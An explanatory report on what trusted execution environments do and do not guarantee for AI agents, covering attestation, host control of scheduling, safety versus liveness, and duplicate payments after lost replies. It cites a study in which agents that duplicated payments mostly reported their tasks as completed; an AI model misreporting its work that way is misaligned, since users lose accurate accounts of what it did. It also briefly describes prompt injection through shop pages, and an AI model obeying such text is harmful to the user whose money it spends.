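# Confidentiality and liveness limits of trusted execution environments for AI agents

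## What does a trusted execution environment protect when an AI agent runs inside it?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest. The operating system and the machine's administrators cannot read the data of a program running there or alter its code without detection. On an ordinary computer, whoever controls the operating system or the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) can read the data of every program running on it. Encryption protects files on a disk and messages on a network, but a program normally has to decrypt data before computing on it, which leaves the data readable in memory. TEEs protect data during that computation, and the industry calls their use confidential computing.

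The usual definition of a trusted execution environment (TEE) comes from *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body under the Linux Foundation. Under this definition, a TEE gives some level of assurance that unauthorised parties cannot view or change data in use, or change the code. Those parties include other programs, the operating system and hypervisor, administrators, the service provider and the owner of the hardware. The operator and everything it controls make up the host, which TEE designers treat as a possible attacker. The definition does not oblige the host to run the program, and the consortium lists denial of service (stopping or starving the program) among the attacks that current hardware does not address.

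An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a multi-step task, calls outside services to carry it out and keeps notes as it goes. To be useful, it needs some of its owner's authority, typically in the form of a private cryptographic key. Bursell warns in *Protecting Agentic AI Workloads with Confidential Computing* (2026) that anyone who can read the machine's memory can copy that key and gain every power the owner delegated, up to making unlimited charges on a company's credit card.

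For example, a purchasing agent might run in a confidential virtual machine (CVM), a whole virtual machine protected by a TEE, on a server whose owner the agent's user does not trust. The agent holds a payment credential, and its program refuses any purchase that would bring total spending above 1,000 dollars. Confidentiality means that the server's owner cannot learn the credential. Integrity means that the owner cannot change the agent's code or spending limit without detection. Freshness means that when the agent looks up how much it has already spent, it gets the latest figure rather than an outdated one. Liveness means that the agent eventually runs and the purchase it has chosen goes through.

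Vendors build TEEs to provide confidentiality and integrity. AMD's current design also provides freshness for working memory, but not for the disk. No vendor's TEE provides liveness.

### Enclaves, confidential virtual machines and GPUs

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares six platforms that an agent's developer might use: Intel SGX, Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Arm TrustZone, Arm CCA and NVIDIA's H100 graphics processor in its confidential mode. Much of the difference between them is in how much software runs inside the protected environment.

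Intel SGX protects part of a single program, called an enclave. The developer splits the application into two parts. One handles the secrets in encrypted memory, and the other interacts with the operating system and passes data in and out of the enclave through narrow, checked channels. According to the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), the small protected part is easier to review, but rewriting applications this way was such a burden that developers turned to frameworks that put the entire application in the enclave, and so lost that advantage. Enclaves also handled memory-intensive programs poorly and did not support GPUs, which rules out most large language models.

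A CVM encloses a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, and existing software runs there without changes. AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX and Arm CCA all work this way. However, a bug anywhere in that operating system can expose the agent. Arm's older TrustZone, common in phones, mostly hosts small services that the device's vendor selects. ANSSI does not consider TrustZone because it does not let a remote party check what is running.

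Large models run on GPUs, but a CVM's protection stops at the main processor, which blocks every outside device, including the GPU, from the CVM's private memory. NVIDIA works around this with a "bounce buffer" in ordinary shared memory, through which its driver inside the CVM exchanges encrypted data with the GPU. The host can read the buffer but cannot decrypt its contents. NVIDIA's release notes (2025) list single-GPU support for this on its Hopper and Blackwell generations. Recent AMD processors can also give a suitable device direct access to a CVM's private memory once the device has proved its identity, which removes the need for the buffer.

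### A protected start, step by step

AMD's SEV-SNP illustrates the sequence well, and the other CVM designs follow much the same pattern. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai, gives the details.

The host begins the launch, because the machine belongs to it. It passes the agent's initial software image, page by page, to the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip with its own firmware. For each page the secure processor computes

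new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page's contents, its address, its type, its permissions)

where SHA-384 is a standard function that condenses any input to a short fingerprint. Each digest contains the one before it, so a change of one byte, or the same pages in a different order, produces a different final value. That value is the launch measurement. It normally covers the virtual machine's firmware, the Linux kernel, the first small file system, the kernel's start-up options and the initial state of the processor. It does not cover disks that the machine mounts later or code that it downloads. The weights of a language model usually arrive in just that way, so the measured software has to check them itself before it loads them.

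When the secure processor sets up a virtual machine, it generates a random key for that machine alone and loads the key into the memory controller, where no software on the host can read it. Data stays unencrypted in the registers and caches inside the processor package, and the controller encrypts it on its way to the memory chips.

Encryption alone would not stop the host from swapping one encrypted page for another or restoring an older copy, because the host controls which physical page each address maps to. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table of who owns each physical page and which address it belongs to. The virtual machine must accept each page once before using it, and any reassignment by the host cancels that acceptance. If the host swaps a page, the next access raises a fault, so a read from private memory returns either the last value written or an exception. Asad and colleagues write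 that the correct response to such a fault is to terminate. The host can therefore end the agent's work by swapping a page.

Remote attestation then lets a distant party verify that this happened. The running virtual machine requests a report of about one kilobyte from the secure processor. The report contains the launch measurement, the launch policy (whether debugging is on, for instance), the firmware versions and 64 bytes chosen by the virtual machine. The secure processor signs it with a key derived from secrets in the chip's fuses and from the firmware version. If the agent uses the 64 bytes for a fingerprint of the public key for its encrypted connection, whoever checks the report knows that the connection ends inside this virtual machine. If it includes a random number that the checking party has just sent, the report cannot be an old one.

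The verifier, the party that checks the report, might be the user's laptop. It reads the chip's identity and firmware version from the report, fetches the matching certificates from AMD, traces them to a copy of AMD's root certificate that it already holds, and checks the signature. This proves only that a genuine AMD chip produced the report. The verifier must then check that the measurement and the 64 bytes match the expected values, that debugging is off, and that the firmware is recent enough. To know the expected measurement, the user needs a build of the agent that is byte-for-byte identical every time, and a stray timestamp in a file is enough to prevent that.

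The user's laptop sends the payment credential only after it has checked the connection. The credential could not safely go in the image, because the host had the image before launch. ANSSI recommends cryptographically tying the release of secrets to a successful attestation, but in October 2025 it found no mature software that did this.

The user can optionally sign the expected measurement in advance, and the secure processor will then refuse to complete the launch of any other image. This blocks the wrong software but does not give the user a way to start the right software.

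Attestation identifies the loaded software but does not assess its quality, so a badly written agent passes as easily as a good one. A break-in after launch does not change the launch measurement. Attestation also assumes that nobody can forge a report or redirect the connection, but researchers have done both.

### What has to be correct

The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work properly for the guarantees to hold. ANSSI divides it into what the manufacturer provides (the processor, the memory controller and their firmware) and what the user provides (the software inside the enclave or CVM). In practice, users rarely provide all of that software, because cloud companies commonly supply the virtual machine's firmware and its virtual security chip. The attestation report may not cover every layer these companies add. Even after attesting the machine, a user may still be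 relying on code from the cloud company they meant to exclude.

The user of an AMD machine trusts that AMD built the chip without a back door, keeps its root keys safe, wrote firmware without exploitable flaws and issues authentic certificates. According to the Swiss NCSC, the country's cybersecurity authority, the operator has no access if the hardware meets its requirements, so in practice users trust the hardware's supplier instead of the operator.

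Asad and colleagues point out that the model also relies on whoever physically holds the server not to attack the chip or the memory bus with special equipment. That is usually the same company that runs the hypervisor, so the design treats the company as hostile when it runs the hypervisor but honest when it holds the hardware. The purchasing agent's user cannot rely on that distinction, because the owner they distrust has the server in a rack and can open it.

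This explains why the Confidential Computing Consortium and ANSSI can sound so far apart. Bursell, who directs the consortium, calls confidential computing a perfect fit for agents. ANSSI considers it not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, and tells users worried about this to choose an operator they trust or run their own hardware. The consortium aims only to make attacks not worthwhile for the attacker, and it concedes that states and some academics weigh the cost differently. By that standard, the safety of an agent with a $1,000 limit depends on how cheap attacks have become and how many agents one successful attack compromises at once. ANSSI's caution seems the better starting point for a user who has a particular operator in mind.

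### Which parts of an agent fit inside

An agent has several parts, and they do not all fit inside the same trusted execution environment. The table lists the parts of the purchasing agent.

| Part of the agent | Where it can lie | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Model: weights and the software that runs them | Inside the CVM, with the GPU in confidential mode | Everything sent to the model, if another company hosts it without protection |
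| Working context: instructions, conversation, pages just read | Inside, in private memory | False or hostile text that arrives from outside |
| Long-term memory: past orders, total spent | Encrypted on the host's disk, readable only inside | Deletion, or an older copy in place of the latest |
| Credentials: the payment key | Inside, after attestation | Misuse by whoever receives a credential the agent sends out |
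| Tools: shop, bank, search | The check before each call inside, the service itself outside | Wrong answers, or no answer |
| Network | Outside | Dropped or late messages; their size and timing |

The working context includes a cache of intermediate results that a language model keeps, while generating text, for everything it has read so far. Someone who obtains this cache can reconstruct much of the conversation. On a machine with a GPU, the cache sits in the GPU's memory, so a CVM without a confidential GPU leaves one of the agent's most revealing records unprotected.

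An agent's long-term memory is where a TEE's protection most often falls short of what users expect. A TEE can "seal" data by encrypting it with a key that exists only in the TEE or the hardware, then give the ciphertext to the host for storage. If the host alters a sealed record, the record fails its check, but an older, unaltered record still passes. Suppose an agent with a 1,000-dollar limit had spent 200 dollars by Monday and 900 by Friday. If it restarted on Friday from Monday's record, it could spend another 800 dollars. Restarting from an older saved state that still passes its checks is called rollback, and Forough and colleagues list resistance to it as something a TEE does not provide without additional mechanisms.

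The hardware's protection does not extend to what an agent's tools return. The program inside the TEE can check a purchase against the 1,000 dollar limit before sending the order, and encryption ensures that the order is unaltered if it reaches the shop. But the shop may still quote a false price. Worse, its web page may contain text that the model reads as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. Forough and colleagues say that a TEE does not prevent this, because the hardware faithfully executes an agent that has been tricked. Enforcing the limit in ordinary code therefore protects the user better than telling the model to spend no more than 1,000 dollars, because the model cannot override the code.

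### What the host still controls

The host cannot read the credential, yet the agent depends on it for nearly everything else. From the account of SEV-SNP by Asad and colleagues one can draw up a list:

- The host starts the agent, and can pause it, move it to another machine or shut it down at any moment.
- It hands out processor time. It chooses when each of the virtual machine's processors runs and for how long.
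- It supplies memory, and may supply too little, or memory that responds slowly.
- It delivers interrupts, the signals that tell a processor something has happened. Optional modes restrict which interrupts it may inject. None of them stops it from delaying one.
- It carries every network message. It cannot read or forge the contents of an encrypted connection, but it can hold a message back or discard it.
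- It stores the agent's files and can withhold them, or return old ones.
- It stands between the agent and the usual sources of time. Recent AMD chips offer a clock that the hypervisor cannot skew, but the feature is optional and the attestation report does not directly show whether it is on.

The clock matters more for an agent than for most programs. Without knowing the time, an agent can't tell whether an offer that closes at noon is still open or whether a permission that lapses after an hour is still valid. Even with a reliable clock, an agent that has been stopped for an hour can learn only that the hour has passed.

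Some SEV-SNP virtual machines contain a small security module that runs at a higher privilege level than the main system. The main system must ask the hypervisor to run this module, but the hypervisor might return control without doing so. To detect this, the main system sets a flag that only the module can clear, and checks it afterwards. If the flag is still set, the main system knows that the module never ran and can ask again, but it cannot force the hypervisor to run it.

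The primer describes the lack of guaranteed availability as an inherent limit: "Availability cannot be enforced against an adversary who controls the power switch." A simple proof shows that the same holds for any design in which the host decides what runs. Operators who need a service to stay up have to rely on something outside the TEE, such as spare machines with another provider.

### Two places to draw the boundary

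Two recent research systems put whole agents behind such a wall, and they draw it in different places for different adversaries.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system for cloud servers with AMD SEV-SNP and an NVIDIA H100. Omega runs many agents in a single confidential virtual machine (CVM), because giving each agent its own scales poorly: a CVM took about 18 seconds to start in the paper's tests, and a server can run only around 500 at once. Starting another agent inside an existing CVM takes roughly a tenth of a second. The AMD hardware enforces privilege levels within the CVM. A small monitor runs at the highest level, the platform software and an orchestrator that manages the agents run below it, and the agents and the service that holds the model run at the lowest. These levels keep agents out of the memory of the software above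 them. Because all the agents share the lowest level, the platform software gives each one its own address space so that it can't access another agent's memory.

The agents have no direct network or disk access. Each call to a tool or another agent goes through the orchestrator, which checks it against rules set by the agent's provider and the user. The rules can cap an argument's value and count how often an agent has called a function, so it would be easy to limit the price of each purchase and the number of purchases. For long-term memory, Omega keeps an encrypted log on the host's storage and stamps every entry with a value from a trusted counter, which is meant to reveal when an older copy has been substituted. The CVM's report incorporates the GPU's attestation, so the user checks both together.

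Bodea and colleagues assume an adversary who controls the scheduler and can delay and reorder the agents' work, so they do not claim that Omega defends against denial of service. Their formal proof of the attestation protocol also leaves out availability, because an attacker who can drop every message can stop everything.

In tests on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, an agent using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 5 to 20 per cent less time per turn on Omega than with one confidential virtual machine (CVM) per agent. Each turn took 7 per cent longer on average than on ordinary virtual machines and 36 per cent longer than in containers (lightweight packages that share one operating system), both of which ran with the GPU's confidential mode switched off. Attestation adds 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent, though caching removes most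 of that after the first use. The prototype ran without the privilege levels that should shield the monitor and the platform software from the agents, and without the measured start-up of its inner software. An estimate based on a separate small test is that switching between levels would add at most 0.03 per cent. That may well be right, but nobody has yet timed the complete design.

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) is designed for phones and other personal devices. It uses Arm CCA, which calls its CVMs realms, and runs the agent's program, the model and the third-party applications in separate realms. This separation lets the companies that made each of them keep secrets from one another and from the device's operating system. The realms exchange data through shared memory that the operating system cannot reach. The TCB excludes the hypervisor, which has some 300,000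 lines of code, and about 27,000 lines of firmware check what the hypervisor does to the realms. The hypervisor still allocates their memory and schedules their processor time.

Abdollahi and colleagues assume that users trust their own device, and the ordinary operating system handles what the user types before the agent receives it. AgenTEE therefore protects the suppliers' property on a customer's machine. On a stranger's server, the same arrangement would expose the purchasing agent's orders to the stranger, from whom the user wants to hide them, unless the user's connection ended inside the agent's realm.

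In tests with two agents and two small models, AgenTEE took less than 5.15 per cent longer than ordinary processes and less than 2.53 per cent longer than ordinary virtual machines. No commercial chip with Arm CCA existed, so the team used a prototype of it on a cheap development board without a GPU. On that board, a single chatbot query to a 1-billion-parameter model took 290 seconds, compared with 278 without protection. The model alone needed almost five minutes, so passing messages between realms took up a tiny share of the total time. On a fast phone, the percentage slowdown could be higher.

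## Why can it not guarantee that the agent will run?

Omega, AgenTEE and the commercial designs they build on all let the hypervisor control when an agent gets processor time. Stronger encryption would not change this, because protecting an agent's data and making sure the agent runs are different kinds of requirement. Computer scientists have had exact definitions of both kinds since the 1980s.

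### Safety and liveness

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, where each step of the program produces the next state. If the program halts, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of such runs, and a program has the property if every run it can produce belongs to the set.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. If a run breaks the property, then it does so at some definite point, after which no continuation can repair it:

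if run σ is not in P, then for some i, (the first i states of σ) followed by β is not in P, for every β

The purchasing agent's spending limit is a safety property because, if payments exceed 1,000 dollars, anyone with a full record can identify the step that broke the limit.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Here every finite stretch of a run, whatever it contains, can still turn out well:

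for every finite stretch α there is some β such that α followed by β is in P

"The agent eventually places the order" is a liveness property because, however long the agent has done nothing, it might still place the order next.

"Defining Liveness" (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a user wants a purchasing agent to buy a printer without overspending. The safety property is that the agent never overspends, and the liveness property is that it eventually buys the printer. A TEE helps only with the safety property.

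Integrity and freshness are safety properties in this sense. Confidentiality is similar, because although its formal definition compares pairs of runs, a leak also happens at a definite point. If the host stops the agent for good, the agent's last state repeats forever. A stopped agent does not overspend, reveal its credential or accept altered data, so stopping it breaks none of these properties. The exception is a requirement with a deadline. "The agent answers within an hour" is also a safety property, because the end of the hour is a definite point, and the host can violate it by not running the agent.

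Proving safety means showing that every step preserves some condition, and hardware can enforce such a condition by blocking any step that would break it. Proving liveness usually means finding a quantity that shrinks with each step and cannot shrink forever, such as the number of steps left in a task, which works only if the steps happen.

On an AMD server, the hypervisor decides whether the agent runs. As Asad and colleagues explain, a virtual machine runs only after the hypervisor executes an instruction called VMRUN. It stops when something returns control to the hypervisor, such as an outside interrupt, a request to a device or a missing page of memory, and then waits for the next VMRUN. This cycle repeats millions of times a second. Encryption hides the agent's registers while it waits, but the agent has no key or instruction that would make the hypervisor run it again.

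The hardware's own defences can also stop the agent. Under SEV-SNP, a swapped page can do this. Intel explains in its white paper *Intel Trust Domain Extensions* that a failed memory-integrity check terminates a TDX virtual machine. Under Arm CCA, an access to a realm's data can halt the realm. All three designs protect integrity by stopping execution, and a host that only wants to stop the agent can exploit this.

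### Host-side and guest-side liveness

*Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (Weerasena, Das and Mishra, 2026) applies this distinction to AMD's technology. Das works at AMD. The paper models the machine as a sequence of states m₀, m₁, m₂, .... In each state, either the hypervisor (h) or the guest (v), which is the protected virtual machine, is executing. The attacker controls the hypervisor and can start, pause and terminate guests, but cannot directly change a guest's protected state.

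Their definition of integrity leaves scheduling to the attacker. It compares two runs in which the guest starts in the same state, receives the same inputs and executes at the same points. The guest's states and outputs must match across the two runs, whatever else the attacker does. An attacker who never lets the guest execute therefore does not breach integrity.

Availability needs its own formula, which has two conditions for every point i:

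- Host-side liveness: if curr(mᵢ) = v, then curr(mⱼ) = h for some j ≥ i.
- Guest-side liveness: if curr(mᵢ) = h and the guest is ready, then for some j > i, curr(mⱼ) = v and S(mⱼ) ≠ S(mᵢ).

Here curr(m) is whichever of the two is executing in state m, and S(m) is the state of the guest. Host-side liveness means that the hypervisor always gets the processor back. Guest-side liveness means that a guest with work to do eventually runs and makes progress. Weerasena and colleagues describe S as the guest's stage of life, such as running or deactivated, but the formula makes sense only if S also includes memory and registers, because a guest can do useful work without leaving the running stage.

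Even a guarantee of guest-side liveness would be weak, because it would set no time limit. A host could satisfy it by letting the agent execute one instruction a day.

The team modeled AMD's specification in Rosette, a programming language that passes logical questions to an automatic solver. They report that all 14 confidentiality properties and all 7 integrity properties held. Host-side liveness also held, but guest-side liveness failed. In the counterexample, the guest is ready to run, but the hypervisor keeps the processor or gives it to something else, and the specification allows every step. Weerasena and colleagues conclude that no TEE based on virtual machines can guarantee guest-side liveness while the hypervisor is untrusted.

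That argument is sound without the software check, which adds little to it. As printed in the paper, the code for host-side liveness reports a pass when the solver can find no run free of violations, but it should do so when the solver can find no run with a violation. AMD's account of the timer interrupt that returns control to the hypervisor is better evidence for the host-side liveness result.

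According to the paper, SEV-SNP also reduces the risk of denial of service, because the hardware rejects illegal changes to memory ownership. This may help when a hypervisor has a bug, but it does little against a hostile hypervisor, which can stop the guest without breaking any rule the hardware enforces.

### Ways to stop an agent

The simplest way for the host to stop an agent from running is never to start it. Building a protected machine requires the host's cooperation throughout. Under TDX, for example, the hypervisor supplies the memory and calls Intel's security module, signed code that mediates between the hypervisor and the guests, to add the pages of the initial image. If the host refuses to start the agent, the user receives no attestation report, and the host cannot forge one unless the hardware has a flaw. But the user cannot tell a refusal from a broken server or a failed network.

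An agent notices nothing while it is paused, and its user sees only that it has stopped responding. The agent's memory and registers stay intact, and it resumes at the next instruction as if no time had passed. To discover the gap afterwards, it needs a clock that the host cannot adjust. Intel designed TDX so that the hypervisor cannot intercept the guest's reads of the processor's time-stamp counter, and *SEV-SNP* (Kalra and Roth, 2022) lists a "Secure TSC" among the features of AMD's design. An agent that records the counter every second could detect an hour-long pause from the gap between two records, but it still could not tell a hostile pause from a routine move to another server.

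The host can also starve the agent by giving it, say, one millisecond of processor time per second. With a reliable clock, the agent can measure how slowly it is working, and the user can see that valid replies are arriving late. Neither can tell why, because an overloaded server causes the same delays. Starvation may be enough to defeat the agent's purpose, for example if the agent finishes choosing at one o'clock but the shop's offer closed at noon.

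Whether the agent can detect that the host is withholding memory depends on how the host does it. If the agent asks for more memory and the host refuses, the agent's operating system can detect the failure. If the host reassigns a page already in use, a SEV-SNP guest gets an exception when it next touches that page. But if the host removes the page from its address tables, the agent's next access hands control to the hypervisor, which is supposed to supply the page and resume the guest. If it never does, the agent stays frozen in the middle of an instruction and detects nothing. Even an agent that detects the problem may be unable to shut down in an orderly way, because it has to send interrupts to halt its other virtual processors, and the host controls their delivery. The user might receive an error message if the agent had time to send one and the host let it through.

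If the host cuts off the network or the disk, the agent keeps running but is isolated. The agent can notice that an expected reply has not come, but it cannot tell whether the host discarded the request, the shop's website is down or a cable has failed. The user cannot tell either, though reaching the shop's website from another connection would rule out a fault there. A host that blocks only certain messages is harder to catch, because the agent otherwise appears to work normally.

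The host can also let the agent run but stop it from proving what it is. A TDX guest can obtain a local report from the security module, but a remote party needs a signed version called a quote. To get one, the guest must ask the hypervisor to pass the report to a separate signing enclave. If the hypervisor refuses, the user receives no valid quote and cannot tell whether the request was blocked, the agent never started, or the host loaded different software. The user should then withhold the payment credential, which keeps the money safe but leaves the agent useless.

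Neglecting updates can have the same effect. A platform counts as up to date only if each trusted component meets the minimum version published by its maker. If the host does not install a security update, a strict verifier will reject the platform even though the agent is unchanged. The user must then accept a known weakness or do without the agent.

Destroying the virtual machine does the most lasting damage. When the host terminates a SEV guest, as Weerasena and colleagues describe, the secure processor invalidates the guest's encryption key so that nobody, including the user, can recover the contents of its memory. This protects confidentiality, but it also means that the agent's plans and notes since its last save are permanently lost. Records on disk may survive, but the host can delete them. If the key that seals them exists only in one chip, destroying that chip also makes the records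 unreadable. The agent cannot detect its own destruction, though a replacement may notice missing records. The user sees the connection drop but has no proof that the agent will never return. A user who keeps another copy of the payment credential can at least start again.

### Slow or stopped

Suppose the agent's last message reached the user's laptop at ten o'clock and it is now noon. The laptop's record covers only a finite part of the run. Under Alpern and Schneider's definition of liveness, any finite part can still continue into a run where the agent replies, so waiting never proves that the agent has stopped.

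A time limit does not solve this, however long it is. If the user decides that two hours of silence means the agent has stopped, the host can pause the agent for two hours and one minute and then let it continue. When the two hours are up, the user has the same evidence as if the host had destroyed the agent.

Attestation can show that the agent ran recently, but it cannot ensure that the agent keeps running. The user can send a fresh random number and ask for a report that contains it. A valid report proves that the agent ran after the user sent the number. But the host might have stopped the agent while the report was on its way, so the user can't be sure that it is still running. Regular check-ins shorten the period of doubt but don't remove it.

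A user can detect a missed deadline with certainty. If the agent has to answer by noon on the user's own clock, the user knows at noon whether it has. The user can then act, but should not assume that the agent has stopped permanently. If the user starts a replacement with the same payment credential and a fresh spending record, the original may resume an hour later, and the two could spend 1,000 dollars each. Cancelling the old credential before starting the replacement would prevent that.

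### What the vendors exclude

AMD openly acknowledges this limit. Its white paper on SEV-SNP (2020) distinguishes two kinds of availability and gives an example attack on each: a guest that refuses to give up the processor, and a hypervisor that refuses to run a guest. AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can always regain control or terminate a guest without its consent. It doesn't guarantee guests a minimum running time, because a hostile hypervisor can leave a guest idle forever. In slides for AMD, Singh explains that the "Hypervisor retains control of resource allocation and scheduling."

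The threat model also determines which problems AMD will fix. AMD's security bulletin *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* describes an attack that requires physical access to the motherboard. AMD declines to issue any mitigation because the attack falls outside the threat table in the white paper. It would probably respond the same way to a report that a hypervisor can starve a guest.

Intel also says that protecting a guest against denial of service by the hypervisor "is not a security objective of Intel TDX". It excludes such attacks in its security specification for Linux running inside a TDX guest too, explaining that the guest's resources are "fully under the control of the VMM" (the hypervisor).

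The *Arm CCA Security Model* (Arm, 2021) describes "specific security guarantees to both Realms and to the hosting environment", since neither side trusts the other. CCA guarantees realms confidentiality and integrity, but does not guarantee that their code and data will remain available.

The Confidential Computing Consortium also excludes denial of service, and suggests that software projects and service providers may offer mitigations. But the purchasing agent's user suspects the service provider of being the attacker. The consortium also excludes attacks that involve scraping chips or tampering with them at the factory. Those require rare skills and equipment, whereas any operator can stop a virtual machine with an ordinary management command, which makes denial of service by far the easiest attack on the list.

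### Why designers accept this

Cloud companies run many customers' virtual machines, called guests, on the same hardware. If a guest could refuse to give up a processor, one customer could deprive the others of it and prevent the company from repairing or restarting the server. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023), a study by Google's security teams, lists three goals an attacker might have (leaking a guest's secrets, manipulating its behaviour and denying service to the host) but does not include denying service to the guest.

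Confidentiality makes the power to stop a guest more important to the host. On an ordinary server, an operator who suspects that a virtual machine is attacking other computers can inspect its memory. If the virtual machine is protected, the operator can see its network traffic and resource use but not what the program inside is doing. The operator's main remaining options are to cut its connections or shut it down, and a guest that could block a shutdown could keep using the server against the operator's will.

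Host-side and guest-side liveness are compatible, since the hypervisor and the agent could take turns forever. But to guarantee those turns, a designer would have to put the timer and the scheduler under the control of trusted hardware or firmware. That would enlarge the TCB and reduce the operator's control over its own processors. Even then, the operator could disconnect the network or switch off the power.

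## What happens when the host refuses or delays an action the agent was authorised to take?

Even if an agent gets all the processor time it needs, it still has to act through the host, which controls whether and when a payment request leaves the machine.

### From decision to payment

Suppose the purchasing agent has settled on a printer for 400 dollars. Six things then have to happen:

1. Ordinary code inside the TEE checks the price against what is left of the 1,000-dollar limit. The host can freeze the agent at this point but cannot change the result.
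2. The same code signs a payment order with the agent's private key. Again, the host can only freeze the agent.
3. The agent opens an encrypted connection to the bank. The two sides exchange several messages to set it up, and the host can hold the first of them before the bank knows that anyone is calling.
4. The agent hands the encrypted order to the host, which sends it on, holds it or drops it.
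5. The bank checks the signature and the account, and pays the shop. The host has no control over this step.
6. The bank's reply comes back over the host's network, where the host can hold or drop it too.

The host can choose which messages to block without reading them. The network needs a destination address to deliver a message, so the address travels unencrypted, and the host also sees the message's size and when it was sent. Forough and colleagues note that an operator can still learn which tool an agent called, when, and how often. If the agent contacts its bank only to pay, every connection to the bank reveals that it is making a payment. The host could block those connections and still let the agent browse shops.

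Encryption limits how precisely the host can interfere. Under TLS, the usual protocol for encrypted connections, each side counts the messages and ends the connection if one is missing or out of order, so the host can't drop one order and deliver later ones on the same connection. It also can't hold an order for long, because the bank will eventually close a silent connection and the encrypted order is useless on any other. But the host can get around this by holding the first message of the connection, or by freezing the agent just before it sends the order. Some signed orders, such as blockchain transactions, don't depend on a particular connection, so the host can hold one for a week and then deliver it.

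The check in step 1 works in one direction only. *AESP*, a proposed payment protocol for agents, puts the signing functions behind such a check, so the agent can request a signature but cannot produce one. *AESP* (2026) warns that the guarantee is void if the agent can reach the signing functions by another route. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) describes a design that can keep the agent's keys and decision logic in a TEE. If the key stays secret and the bank accepts nothing else, then

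the bank pays ⇒ the agent's code signed the order

but the reverse does not hold. The check can stop a purchase of 1,100 dollars by withholding the signature. It cannot make a purchase of 400 dollars happen, because a signature has no effect until it reaches the bank.

### The lost reply

Now suppose the agent has sent the order and no reply comes. The order may never have reached the bank. The bank may have paid, and the host may have dropped the reply. Or the host may still be holding the order. The agent sees the same silence in all three cases, and the right response differs:

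| What happened | Agent does not retry | Agent retries with a new order | Agent retries with the same request number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order never reached the bank | No payment | One payment | One payment |
| The bank paid, but the reply never arrived | One payment | Two payments | One payment |
| The host still holds the first order | One payment if the host releases it, otherwise none | Two payments if the host releases it, otherwise one | One payment |

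The table assumes that the retry gets through, and its last column depends on the bank. The agent gives each purchase a unique number, often called an idempotency key, and sends it with every attempt. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, Stripe saves its response to the first request with a given number and returns that response to any later request with the same number, without paying again.

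Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that putting the same number on every copy of an order is enough to ensure exactly one payment, if the bank acts on each number at most once and the agent keeps retrying until it gets a reply. The shared number prevents a second payment, and the retries ensure that at least one happens unless a hostile host never lets an order through. The number therefore guarantees safety, meaning that the agent never pays twice, but liveness, meaning that the payment eventually happens, still depends on the host.

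Li proves that the seemingly simpler solution of checking with the bank before retrying can fail. Suppose an agent's rule always completes the purchase within time T if the first order has vanished, and let λ be the longest time a payment takes to appear in the bank's records. If the first order is still on its way and executes more than T + λ after the agent gave up waiting for a reply, the agent sees exactly what it would see if the order had vanished. It therefore retries, and the shop gets two payments. This holds for every rule that relies only on what the agent can observe. An accidental delay of that length may be rare, but a hostile host can try to cause one by holding the first order until it sees the agent connect again.

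Li also tested nine language models on simulated services with accidental faults. The six strongest models almost always checked before retrying. They repeated the action in 0.5 per cent of cases when the service had acted but its reply had been lost, and in 56 per cent when the first request was still on its way. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying duplicated the action. In a further test with four models, letting agents attach a request number to every action reduced the duplication rate for late requests from 61 to 9 per cent. None of the 432 retries that reused the original number caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a number or changed the number for the retry.

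It is therefore safer for ordinary code inside the TEE, rather than the model, to create the number, store it and attach it to every attempt. The model's reports are also a poor way to detect duplicates. In 90 per cent of the runs in which an agent duplicated an action, it reported the task as completed.

The code should store the number rather than recompute it for each attempt. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) derives the number from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time interval. If the agent recomputed it, the host could delay a retry until the next interval, when the number would be different and the bank would treat the retry as a new purchase.

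Reusing a request's number prevents a double payment only while the payment provider still has that number on record. Stripe may delete a number once it is 24 hours old, and it then treats a request with that number as new. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells clients to retry within 24 hours and then to stop and find out what happened. That is a sensible rule for accidental failures, but a hostile host could let the payment through, drop the reply, and freeze the agent for a day just before it retries. When the agent resumes, it sends the old number, and if Stripe has deleted it, the agent pays twice. Checking a reliable clock before retrying would reduce this risk but not eliminate it, because the host can freeze the agent between the check and the retry.

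A lost reply also leaves the agent unsure how much it has spent. Suppose it has a 1,000-dollar limit and gets no reply to an order for a 400-dollar printer. If it counts unconfirmed payments as spent, it stays within the limit, but the host can use up its budget by dropping orders. Two dropped orders would leave the agent with 200 dollars to spend and no printer. If it ignores unconfirmed payments and keeps reordering, it could pay for three printers and exceed the limit. Having the bank enforce the limit avoids this problem, because the bank has a record of the payments it made.

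Current payment protocols for agents do not always handle lost replies safely. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) models four of them in Tamarin, a program that checks whether any sequence of events can break a stated rule. The modelled attacker can suppress, reorder and replay messages, much as a host can. In one draft for the Machine Payments Protocol, the server adds a charge to the client's running total before it replies. If the reply is lost and the client retries, the server can add the charge again. The server can prevent this by recording the request number, the charge and the result in one indivisible step. The team found the flaw in its model of the draft and did not demonstrate it on a running system, because the code library it examined doesn't implement that part.

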